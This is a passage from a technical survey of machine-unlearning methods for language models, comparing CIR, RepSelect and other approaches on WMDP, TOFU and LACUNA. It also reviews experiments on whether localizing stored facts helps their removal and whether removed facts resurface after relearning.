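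They also compared the gradients for different facts in Llama-3.2-1B. The gradient for the fact about France had a cosine similarity of 84% with the one for Spain, but only 8% with the one for "Diamond contains carbon". Its similarity with the gradients for translations of the same fact was 54% for German and 16% for Russian. These numbers measure how much the updates overlap, not what the model forgot after unlearning.

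### Removing what many texts have in common

Blocking a whole row or column is still crude, because one input can help to represent several concepts. Xiao and colleagues made the same objection to importance scores for single weights when they introduced ReGLU. CIR therefore removes combinations of inputs:

1. Run the forget texts through the model and record each feed-forward module's input activations and output gradients.
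2. Find the mean activation and the main directions in which activations vary around it, using principal component analysis. Do the same for the gradients.
3. Remove these common directions from each new activation and gradient.
4. Multiply the cleaned gradient by the cleaned activation to get the update.

If m is the mean scaled to length 1, and v₁ to v_k are the main directions, step 3 turns an activation a into

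a′ = a − (a·m)m, and then a_clean = a′ − Σ (a′·vᵢ)vᵢ.

Sondej and Yang remove 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and repeat the analysis after every pass through the forget set.

For example, a forget text might have an activation of (10, 1) and a retain text (10, 0), where the first entry belongs to a common direction. An ordinary update is proportional to (10, 1), so it changes the layer's output by 101 units on the forget text and 100 on the retain text. The cleaned activation is (0, 1), which gives changes of 1 and 0. To change the output on the forget text as much as before, the cleaned update has to be scaled up by a factor of 101. The larger update can harm other texts whose activations have even a small component in the second direction. AlphaEdit has the same risk.

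MUDMAN's mask and most importance scores are computed from retain data, but CIR worked best with directions computed from the forget texts. CIR assumes that whatever these texts have in common is general knowledge. This is reasonable for texts about separate virus facts, which share grammar and basic biology. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that CIR is less suitable for removing tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may themselves be common across the texts.

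### CIR against Circuit Breakers

Sondej and Yang compared CIR with Circuit Breakers, which trains a model so that its activations on forget text point away from their original directions while its activations on retain text stay unchanged. They unlearned WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on others from the same subject.

After relearning, the drop in accuracy from CIR was 80 times as large as that from Circuit Breakers on the biology questions and 30 times as large on the cybersecurity questions. CIR was limited to a 0.1% rise in loss on ordinary text, while Circuit Breakers was allowed 3%. With the 0.1% limit, no competing method lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point.

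Ratios like these are unstable because Circuit Breakers barely lowered accuracy. If a method lowers accuracy by half a point, a further drop of half a point would halve CIR's advantage. The NeurIPS abstract of the same paper gives ratios of 30 and 6.

The search for the best layers shows more clearly what the filter adds. In those runs, all the methods had a limit of 0.5% and did no retain training. With changes to layers 6 to 12, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers' unlearning loss alone (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy fell to 43.7% when the CIR filter was added, and to 37.4% with a new loss that acts directly on the outputs of the feed-forward modules. The filter therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the 19.8-point drop.

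In the main tests, CIR also included training on a retain set. Without this training, and with the 0.1% limit, accuracy after relearning was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, so the filter reduced the need for this training but did not remove it.

Sondej and Yang also propose that damage to other knowledge makes unlearning easier to undo. In 50 runs with variants of CIR, relearning did not reverse forgetting that happened before the loss on retain text had risen by 0.1%, but it reversed most of the forgetting that happened later. They think that training on related text restores the shared knowledge that unlearning damaged, and that the forgotten facts return with it. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may be specific to this setup.

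### RepSelect: weakening the strongest directions

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) simplifies the procedure. It passes through the forget set once, adds up the gradients for each weight matrix, filters the total and applies a single update. It does not train on a retain set. Before computing the gradients, it trains a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to bring out the unwanted behaviour, for the same reason that MUDMAN uses an adversary.

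The filter starts with a singular value decomposition of the summed gradient, which splits the gradient into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength λᵢ. For the 512 strongest pairs, RepSelect multiplies the input part and the output part each by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 strengths. If three pairs have strengths of 10, 5 and 1, filtering the input side makes all three equal to 1. Filtering the output side then gives 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the weights change least along the pair that had the strongest forgetting signal.

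This seems a strange way to forget. Sondej and colleagues justify it by describing the weak directions as specific to the forget set, but this is only partly convincing. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 19.3% of the variance in activations on forget text and 4.5% on retain text, a ratio of 4.3. Directions 301 to 400 accounted for 5.0% and 3.6%, a ratio of 1.4. A rule that selects for high ratios, like the one in selective synaptic dampening, would therefore choose the directions that RepSelect avoids.

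The weak directions are safer in absolute terms because each accounts for about 0.04% of the retain variance, compared with about 0.45% for each of the ten strongest. They are also harder for relearning to reach. Within the directions analysed, the 50 strongest received 34% of the relearning updates, 33% to 41% of the unlearning updates from four common methods, and about 6% of those from RepSelect. When Sondej and colleagues restricted unlearning to one band of directions at a time, the weaker bands generally produced more forgetting for the same disruption, and relearning reversed less of that forgetting.

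### How RepSelect compares

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five forget sets against five methods, including gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. Each method had to stop before the modified model's KL divergence from the original on Wikipedia text exceeded 0.01. In all 15 comparisons, RepSelect reduced the probability of the unwanted answers, measured after relearning, 4 to 40 times as much as the best competitor.

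The table shows results for removing WMDP biology facts from Llama-3.1-8B. Word overlap is the share of the reference text's words that appear in the model's free-form output.

| Method | Answer probability before relearning (%) | Answer probability after relearning (%) | Word overlap on forgotten facts after relearning (%) | Word overlap on retain text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.0 | 16.8 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
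| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 | 25.2 | 30.7 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 | 16.9 | 30.8 |

RepSelect lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by at most 0.5 points in each of the three models, whether it removed the biology facts or answers about abusing animals.

The removal of abusive answers was much less durable. RepSelect reduced their probability in Llama-3.1-8B from 15.6% to 12.8%, but relearning raised it to 17.8%, higher than in the original model. The competing methods did worse in this test because relearning completely reversed their effects.

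A RepSelect result does not fit the earlier claim that forgetting is durable only when it causes almost no damage. When Sondej and colleagues raised the limit on KL divergence from 0.003 to 0.3, the probability of the biology answers after relearning fell from 7.7% to 0.5%. The extra forgetting survived relearning even though MMLU accuracy dropped from about 70% to 49%. RepSelect and CIR are different methods, and their tests measured damage differently, but the 0.1% threshold does not seem to be a general rule.

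### From the filter back to curvature

RepSelect's main experiments took the strong directions from the forget set. Later tests led Sondej and colleagues to recommend computing them from the retain set's gradients and dividing by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ. They derive this version from the quadratic estimate of damage. As in importance weighting, the best update divides the unlearning gradient U by the retain curvature. With K-FAC's input matrix A and output matrix S, it is proportional to

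S⁻¹ U A⁻¹.

The squared strengths only approximate the largest eigenvalues of A and S, because retain gradients that point in opposite directions cancel when RepSelect adds them up, as they do in the batch shortcut for Fisher scores.

With squared strengths, retain-set directions worked better than forget-set directions on three of the five forget sets, for all three models. The largest difference mentioned was for Qwen3.5-9B on facts about famous people, where the answer probability after relearning was 23.8% with retain-set directions and 37.5% with forget-set directions. On the WMDP facts, results from the two sources differed by at most 0.8 points.

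Filtering only the output side with retain directions barely helped, so most of the useful information came from the layer's inputs, as it does in MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Filtering both sides still beat filtering either one alone in 14 of 15 comparisons. Sondej and colleagues did not compare RepSelect with CrispEdit, CurvDelta or any method that uses Fisher scores, so it is unclear how much its filter improves on a direct estimate of curvature.

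## Do importance scores find the right weights? Three controlled tests

Many unlearning methods assume that the least damaging way to remove a piece of knowledge is to find the weights that store it and update only those. This is hard to test on an ordinary language model because nobody knows for certain where it stores a given fact. Three research groups got around this by training new facts into parts of a model that they chose in advance.

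### Causal tracing and model editing

Evidence from model editing had already counted against the assumption. MEMIT's designers used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Causal tracing measures how much restoring a layer's normal state repairs the model's answer to a corrupted prompt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J one at a time, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at several layers and test whether edits worked better where tracing had located the fact.

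Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when erasing a fact instead of replacing it. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

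They suggest this happens because a model gathers information about a subject over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, knowing where a fact is stored would not reveal the best place to change it. However, causal tracing scores whole layers, so this result is only limited evidence about scores for individual weights.

### Random value vectors against selected ones

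Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They worked with value vectors, the columns of the second matrix in a feed-forward layer. The layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by one entry of the key. They trained two models on TOFU, then used NPO to unlearn a tenth of the dataset's authors, updating only 10% of the value vectors. They compared choosing the vectors at random with choosing them by three scores: activations (the size of each vector's contribution on forget text), WAGLE (which combines forget and retain gradients) and MemFlex.

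*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces MemFlex, a method designed to remove private facts about a person, such as where an author lives, while keeping public ones, such as the titles of the author's books. For the forget set and the retain set separately, MemFlex replaces each answer with a random one, computes the gradient, and averages over five such replacements. Training may then change a part of the model only if the forget gradient there is large and the cosine similarity between the two gradients is below a threshold. For example, if the forget gradient is (3, 0), a retain gradient of (0, 2) gives a similarity of 0 and the part qualifies, but a retain gradient of (2, 0) gives a similarity of 1 and it does not. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.95, which excludes only vectors whose two gradients point in almost the same direction.

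In their own tests, Tian and colleagues found that MemFlex improved the combined success of forgetting and retention by an average of 8%. Such comparisons depend on when training stops, because a method that stops early retains more and one that stops late forgets more. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves. They mixed the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 different proportions, and summarised the resulting models with two measures:

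- AUES is the area under the curve that plots extraction strength on the retain set against 1 minus extraction strength on the forget set.
- MU95 is the forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value.

Higher is better for both.

| Vectors updated | AUES, Llama-3.1-8B | MU95, Llama-3.1-8B | AUES, OLMo-2-7B | MU95, OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.9 | 0.582 | −14.1 |
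| Activations | 0.522 | −16.8 | 0.542 | −14.4 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −16.0 | 0.508 | −16.5 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.6 | 0.517 | −15.2 |

Random selection did best in every column, but its lead over WAGLE in the first column was smaller than the variation between random selections. Forget quality was about −20 before unlearning, and the ideal is zero. On that scale, no selection convincingly removed the authors while keeping 95% of utility.

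The scores probably found influential vectors. Random vectors needed a learning rate six times as high as vectors selected by WAGLE or activations to reach nearly complete forgetting. But updating influential vectors did not give a better balance between forgetting and retention.

These results conflict with the original WAGLE experiments, in which WAGLE beat a random mask on TOFU. Those experiments scored individual weights and trained at least 80% of them, so Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison in that form on the Llama model. WAGLE again scored slightly below the random mask on AUES (0.532 compared with 0.536) and further below it on MU95 (−13.5 compared with −11.4). The measures are a more likely cause of the conflict, because the removal score in the original experiments did not compare the model with a retrained one. Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalent check on MemFlex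 in its original form, which selects whole LoRA modules.

### Unlearning where the facts were learned

Random selection might have won only because the scores were poor. To remove that possibility, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the model would learn the forget set:

1. Fine-tune all the weights on the retained authors only, which gives the reference model.
2. Choose 10% of the value vectors at random as the target region, and teach the model the remaining authors by changing only those vectors.
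3. Unlearn these authors by updating either the target region (the "oracle") or an equal number of vectors outside it.

If the storage site mattered, the oracle should have clearly outperformed the random region. Lee and colleagues tested this with four unlearning objectives on both models, using five random seeds for each. The oracle was ahead in 9 of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give, and every p-value was above 0.3. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, the oracle's AUES was 0.619 and the random region's was 0.625. In a further test on invented personal records, the oracle scored 0.482 and the random region 0.473.

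A high p-value does not prove that the two regions are equally good. The average difference in AUES was at most 0.018, so a large benefit is unlikely. MU95 was noisier, with a standard deviation of almost 2 points in some settings, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

None of the four objectives specifies the final values of the updated vectors, so training on them might not take advantage of good localization. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained each region to reproduce the reference model's outputs in every feed-forward layer. Training the random region reproduced these outputs about as well as training the target region. This suggests that changing any of many different sets of weights can bring a model to much the same state.

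Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only feed-forward layers, and that ordinary training does not confine facts to chosen vectors. Their experiment also tests only one part of the case for importance weighting, that it helps to update the weights that hold the forgotten facts. It does not test whether it helps to spare the weights that retained abilities depend on, because both regions are random samples of the value vectors and so matter equally, on average, to the retained authors. The CurvDelta experiments provide better evidence for sparing those weights, since low-curvature directions did better than an equal number of random ones.

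### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA* (July 2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues injected facts at a much finer scale. They continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with profiles of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own 5% of the individual weights, scattered at random through all but the last two blocks. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. With only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise enough.

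Three of the groups supplied the forget set, so the target was 15% of the eligible weights. The other three supplied the retain set. Boglioni and colleagues then measured how well each method's changes matched the target. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen target weight shows a stronger sign of unlearning than a randomly chosen weight outside the target. A method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5. The researchers tried several signs, including the size of the change and whether it reversed the change from learning, and reported the most favourable one for each method.

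They also built an oracle, which applies gradient difference to only the target weights. The table shows results for removing email addresses. "Recall" is the percentage of tokens in the forgotten addresses that the model still predicted correctly.

| Method | AUC, 1B | Recall, 1B (%) | Recall, 7B (%) | MMLU change, 1B | MMLU change, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 37.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
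| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 1.6 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 9.8 | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −1.2 | −1.5 |

SimNPO's AUC was between 0.512 and 0.516 for all four kinds of personal data on both models. SimNPO trains every weight, and if the optimizer was Adam, weights with weak gradients would have moved almost as far as those with strong ones. The AUC could therefore be this low even if the gradients were stronger for the target weights. The oracle's high AUC follows from its design, so its low recall and the small change in MMLU are more informative.

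Boglioni and colleagues then tested whether the data would resurface. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on data about a separate group of people it had memorised, and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least, SimNPO leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large parts of the forget set.

For the numerical fields, phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted resurfacing as well as the oracle did, although its changes matched the target no better than they had for email addresses. Resistance in those cases therefore did not require precise localization. With MemFlex, the larger model leaked no phone numbers. Before the attack, the oracle had removed phone numbers less completely than SimNPO. Recall on the smaller model was 6.3% with the oracle and 1.7% with SimNPO, and on the larger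 model it was 11.0% with the oracle and 1.1% with SimNPO.

### The missing random mask

LACUNA does not test gradient difference on a random 15% of the weights, the control that would show whether the oracle succeeded because of which weights it trained. The oracle also differs from SimNPO in its objective, how many weights it trains and how strongly it protects the retain set. On the smaller model, SimNPO's forget loss counted 300 times as much as its retain loss, compared with 5 times for the oracle.

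Any of these differences could explain part of the oracle's advantage. The oracle may have preserved MMLU accuracy because it froze 85% of the eligible weights, regardless of which ones. MemFlex also froze part of the model, and on the larger model's email addresses it lost no more MMLU accuracy than the oracle, even though its changes matched the target no better than chance.

Lee and colleagues included a random control but did not test resurfacing. Their two measures depend only on the model's outputs, so they could not have detected a benefit that appears only as resistance to resurfacing.

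Suppose the model's score for a forgotten answer is a + b, where a comes from the target region and b from elsewhere. Both start at 0, and learning the fact raised a to 4. The oracle lowers a back to 0. Updating the random region instead leaves a at 4 and lowers b to −4. The score is 0 in both cases, so testing that answer cannot distinguish the two updates. But if later training on something else halves the change to b after the random update, the score rises to 2 and the answer may return. A question that draws on a but not on b would also bring it back.

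It is still unclear whether real models behave this way. Testing this would require running Lee and colleagues' comparison of two regions and then Boglioni and colleagues' attack, and neither group did both.

### Finding the storage site and choosing where to intervene

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether accurate localization leads to a good choice of update. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts by training either its own weights or a LoRA adapter. A localization score identified where the facts were stored with an AUROC (the same measure as LACUNA's AUC) of 0.981, and was right in 17 of 18 matched pairs.

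They then unlearned 36 facts with NPO, once by updating the model's own weights and once by training an adapter, with about 6 million trainable weights each time. Intervening at the storage site worked better for only 17 of the 36 facts.

That figure is weaker evidence against localization than it looks, because the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, almost regardless of where the model had learned them. If half the facts were in each place, as the matched pairs suggest, even a perfect locator would have agreed with the better choice only 17 or 19 times. The experiment shows that the form of an update can matter far more than the storage site, but it provides little evidence about how to choose among weights of the same kind.

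### Scoring the effect of the update

Qian and colleagues propose to score the planned update instead of the storage site. Let u be the gradient of the unlearning objective, so that a small training step moves the weights by −ηu. Let v be the gradient of some other loss that measures a side effect. If training can change only one value vector, the first-order change in that other loss is η times

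e = −v·u,

where the product covers only the weights in that vector. Qian and colleagues compute e for four kinds of data: the forget set (F), the retain set (R), protected behaviour outside the retain set (P) and neutral text (N). The intervention score is

(e_F − max(e_R, e_P, 0)) / (|e_N| + ε),

where ε is a small constant. It is high when the update should raise the forget loss without raising the retain or protected loss, and without having much effect on neutral text.

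Ignoring ε, a vector with e_F = 5, e_R = 4, e_P = 1 and e_N = 0.5 scores (5 − 4)/0.5 = 2. Another vector with e_F = 2, e_R = −1, e_P = 0.2 and e_N = 0.3 scores 1.8/0.3 = 6, so it ranks higher although it contributes less to forgetting. This score and MUDMAN's disruption mask both keep the sign of the gradient, unlike Fisher scores, and both are reliable only for small steps.

The division creates a weakness that selective synaptic dampening also has. A vector with e_F = 0.01, no predicted harm and e_N = 0.001 scores 10, higher than the other two, even though updating it would achieve almost nothing. How often this happens depends on ε.

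Because the best vectors may change during training, Qian and colleagues add a revision step. After 160 of 200 training steps, they run a short trial to test whether swapping a few of the vectors would help. If the trial looks promising, they finish training with five alternative selections and keep the one with the highest utility, defined as forgetting minus damage. They report results using the same measure, so revision cannot make the reported result worse. Revision added less than 0.01 to utility with NPO and SimNPO, so nearly all of the method's performance in those two cases came from the initial selection.

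On LACUNA's larger model, Qian and colleagues' method had higher average utility in all six comparisons with other selection methods using NPO or SimNPO. With gradient difference, its utility averaged 102.6 over the four kinds of personal data, while five of the eight other selection methods scored higher and the best reached 109.7. Most of this gap came from birth cities, where the method trailed all eight alternatives. Without birth cities, it led the best alternative by 0.01 on average but scored lower in five of the nine paired runs. With new random seeds, the alternative led by 0.86.

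The best selection also depended heavily on the objective. A causal localization method ranked first of ten with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, while a version of FILA's Fisher ratio moved from eighth to second. On data derived from TOFU, the sets of vectors selected using the intervention score for NPO and SimNPO shared only about a quarter of their members. A fact's location in the original model cannot depend on which objective a developer later uses to remove it, so something other than where the fact is stored must help determine which weights are best to update.

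### Localizing the lookup of a fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give the strongest evidence that some kinds of localization help. They argue that causal tracing and similar methods tend to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, and often miss the ones that look the fact up. Updating the answering components can leave the model able to recall the fact when a question is asked in another format.

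To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the model's hidden states. They selected the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose rapidly, such as layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B. They then trained different parts of the model to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the model still gave the right sport, both in the format used for unlearning and as a multiple-choice question.

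| Weights trained | Original format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Training the lookup layers removed far more knowledge than training the components chosen by causal tracing, and somewhat more than training all the weights. Training random components is a weak control, because it did not make the model forget even in the original format, and Guo and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for it.

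In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues edited a model to give false sports for chosen athletes. They then retrained it on the true answers for half of these athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the original knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. However, training all the weights or a random selection of components worked roughly as well as editing the lookup layers. The experiment is better evidence that poor localization does harm than that good localization is better than no localization.

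Another comparison with random choices agrees with the basketball results. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) used causal evidence to select modules for removing hazardous knowledge. Changing those modules lowered WMDP accuracy more than changing random sets of the same size, mainly when the intervention could change only a few modules.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localization works better for facts in feed-forward layers than for skills that depend on attention, because the components behind a skill shift more during training. This difference cannot explain the results of Lee and colleagues, who also studied facts in feed-forward layers.

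### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they selected different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the method selects | How the model learned the facts | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Value vectors | Training confined to 10% of the vectors | Equal number of random vectors | Outputs |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Individual weights | Pretraining confined to scattered weights | No random mask | Outputs, location of changes, resurfacing |
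| Qian and colleagues | Model weights or an adapter | Training through one of the two | The other site | Outputs |
| Guo and colleagues | Whole layers | Ordinary pretraining | Random components, all weights | Outputs in two formats, relearning |

The unit of selection affects how strong a random control is. A random tenth of the value vectors includes some from nearly every layer, so training has many ways to change an answer. A random choice of a few whole layers can miss all the lookup layers. This may be why random selection did well for Lee and colleagues and poorly in the basketball experiment.

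How well random selection compares with other methods also depends on the data. On their TOFU-derived data, Qian and colleagues found that random value vectors beat seven of nine other selection methods with both NPO and SimNPO, in line with Lee and colleagues' results. On LACUNA, however, random vectors ranked ninth of ten with NPO and last with SimNPO.

LACUNA's target weights are scattered at random, so they make up close to 15% of the thousands of weights in every value vector. The scores that beat random selection there must therefore reflect something other than where the knowledge is stored, such as which vectors most influence the forgotten answers. That influence may be easier to isolate on LACUNA, where the forget and retain sets ask for different kinds of personal data, than on TOFU, where both ask similar questions about authors.

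Even if the oracle's resistance to resurfacing comes from its location, a developer could not easily reproduce it in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not store a memory in any small set of weights. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what the model memorises to chosen weights or modules during training, so that the developer knows where to find it.

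## What the scores leave exposed: rare facts, arithmetic and near neighbours

An importance score is an average over a sample of text, so a weight that matters greatly to a few examples can score lower than one that matters slightly to all of them. Deleting the low-scoring parts of a model is one way to find out which abilities depend on them.

### Deleting the low-curvature part of a model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, wanted to stop language models from reciting training text word for word. They worked with OLMo-2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion weights, whose training data are public. Their method has four steps:

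1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and compute K-FAC's input matrix A and output matrix S for each feed-forward weight matrix W.
2. Rotate W into the eigenvector basis, giving C = U_outᵀWU_in.
3. Rank the entries of C by curvature, keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rotate the result back and use it in place of W.

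Merullo and colleagues use the same rotation and ranking as CrispEdit, but their mask deletes part of the original weights, while CrispEdit masks the update and leaves those weights in place. In the larger model, they masked two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25.

One test prompts the model with the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checks whether it produces the next 48. Another uses historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings. The table compares the K-FAC edit with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet trains a mask over individual weights, using a list of memorised passages. The SVD edit deletes each matrix's weakest singular directions and needs no curvature estimate.

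| Method (7B model) | Passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations recited exactly (%) | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| SVD edit | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The K-FAC edit suppressed quotations far better than BalancedSubnet, which had only learned to suppress passages like those on its list. The SVD edit did about as well on this model, so the curvature estimate was not needed to reduce recitation there. The curvature estimate helped more on the smaller model, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could restore some of them.

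### Arithmetic and closed-book recall

The same edit damaged some abilities much more than others. For closed-book questions, the model must recall a fact from its weights, while open-book questions include the fact or a relevant article.

| Test (7B model) | Ability | Original (%) | K-FAC edit (%) | BalancedSubnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Closed-book recall | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA | Closed-book recall | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
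| TriviaQA with article | Open-book answers | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| OpenBookQA with fact | Open-book answers | 88.8 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Calculation | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Boolean expressions | Logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

General deterioration cannot explain this pattern, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the K-FAC edit but lowered the GSM8K score by only 6.5 points, compared with 22.8 for K-FAC. The damage seems to affect calculation more than reasoning. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160, but then added them to get 220 instead of 260.

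Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarer ones. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. Accuracy on the most common relations barely changed, while accuracy on chief executives fell by 78% of its original value. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from measurements on a different model.

An average over many tasks hides most of this damage. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, the average fell by only 2.4 points, from 49.9 to 47.5, but accuracy fell by 17.6 points on multistep arithmetic and 22.8 points on counting objects.

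It is unclear why arithmetic depends on low-curvature directions. The model may have memorised many individual sums, or it may use a precise mechanism that it rarely uses on other text. Either way, a score that rates these directions as unimportant leaves arithmetic unprotected.

### How averaging makes a memory look unimportant

These results seem to contradict earlier research that linked memorised examples to high curvature. Merullo and colleagues reconcile the two by distinguishing the curvature of one example from the average over many. A small weight change can ruin the model's prediction of a memorised passage, so the loss on that passage is steeply curved. But each passage is sensitive to changes in a different direction, so each of those directions looks flat when the curvature is averaged over many passages.

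Suppose the retain set has 1,000 texts. One direction has a curvature of 1 on every text, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 on one text and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Under the quadratic approximation, moving the weights by 0.5 along the second direction adds only 0.0125 to the average loss, a tenth of what the same movement along the first adds. But the loss on the one text that uses the second direction rises by 12.5.

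Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested this explanation without the K-FAC approximation. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and 500 images of random noise with random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Then, for one layer at a time, they computed the exact Fisher information and kept only the part of the weights that lay along the highest-scoring directions. When they kept about 45 directions in the first layer, the network classified real images almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so deleting low-scoring directions there could not separate memorised from general knowledge.

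The separation also depended on the data used to compute the scores. In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the training images false labels. In one of the later layers, Fisher scores computed only on correctly labelled images separated the false labels from the rest, but scores computed on the full training set separated them much less clearly. Including memorised examples in the sample therefore seems to give them some protection. A developer could protect rare facts this way, but only those they think to include.

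### What this implies for low-curvature updates

These results suggest that CrispEdit and CurvDelta may direct their updates towards the parts of a model that hold rare facts and arithmetic. This is an inference, because the deletion experiments did not test either method. The overlap could be large, since Merullo and colleagues deleted the directions that made up the lowest 40% of the curvature, and CrispEdit's setting for ZsRE allows changes in the lowest 30%.

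An edit in these directions may do less harm than deleting them. If a weight component has a value of 2, deletion changes it by 2, whereas an edit might change it by 0.05. By the quadratic formula, damage scales with the square of the change, so the edit does 1/1,600 as much damage to a text that depends on that component. In CrispEdit, LLaMA-3-8B's GSM8K score did not fall after 3,000 ZsRE edits, which is consistent with this.

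There is less evidence that rare facts are safe. MMLU consists of exam questions, so a stable score is weak evidence that the model can still name the head of a small company. The experiments with Moir suggest that including more mathematics in the preservation text can help protect arithmetic, but no sample of practical size can cover every rare fact. A direct test would measure closed-book recall of common and rare facts before and after a projected update, and compare the change with that from an unrestricted update that achieves the same amount of forgetting.

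### Damage close to the forget set

Examples that resemble the forget set are also at risk. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned image classifiers with a retrained model one example at a time. They found that the differences grew with an image's similarity to the forget set, which they call localized collateral forgetting. The comparison with a retrained model matters because deleting data can legitimately change a model's answers about similar examples.

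For gradient ascent in linear regression, they derive the effect exactly. The model predicts xᵀθ for an input x. Each step of gradient ascent on a forgotten input x_f moves the weights along x_f, so it changes the prediction for another input x_q in proportion to the dot product x_q·x_f. Apart from terms that shrink as the training set grows, the expected extra squared error on x_q, compared with retraining, is

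(x_q·x_f)² × a constant that does not depend on x_q.

If all inputs have length 1, the extra error on a retained example with a similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one is 81 times the extra error on an example with a similarity of 0.1.

Dolgova and Stich then removed half the couch images from a ResNet-56 classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Influence unlearning, one of the methods they tested, multiplies the forget gradient by an estimate of the inverse curvature, so it is a form of importance weighting. SalUn trains the model on random labels for the forget set but changes only the weights with large forget gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent.

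| Method | All retained images | Retained couches | Removed couches | Couches in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| SalUn | 94.3 | 81.2 | 67.2 | 43.0 |

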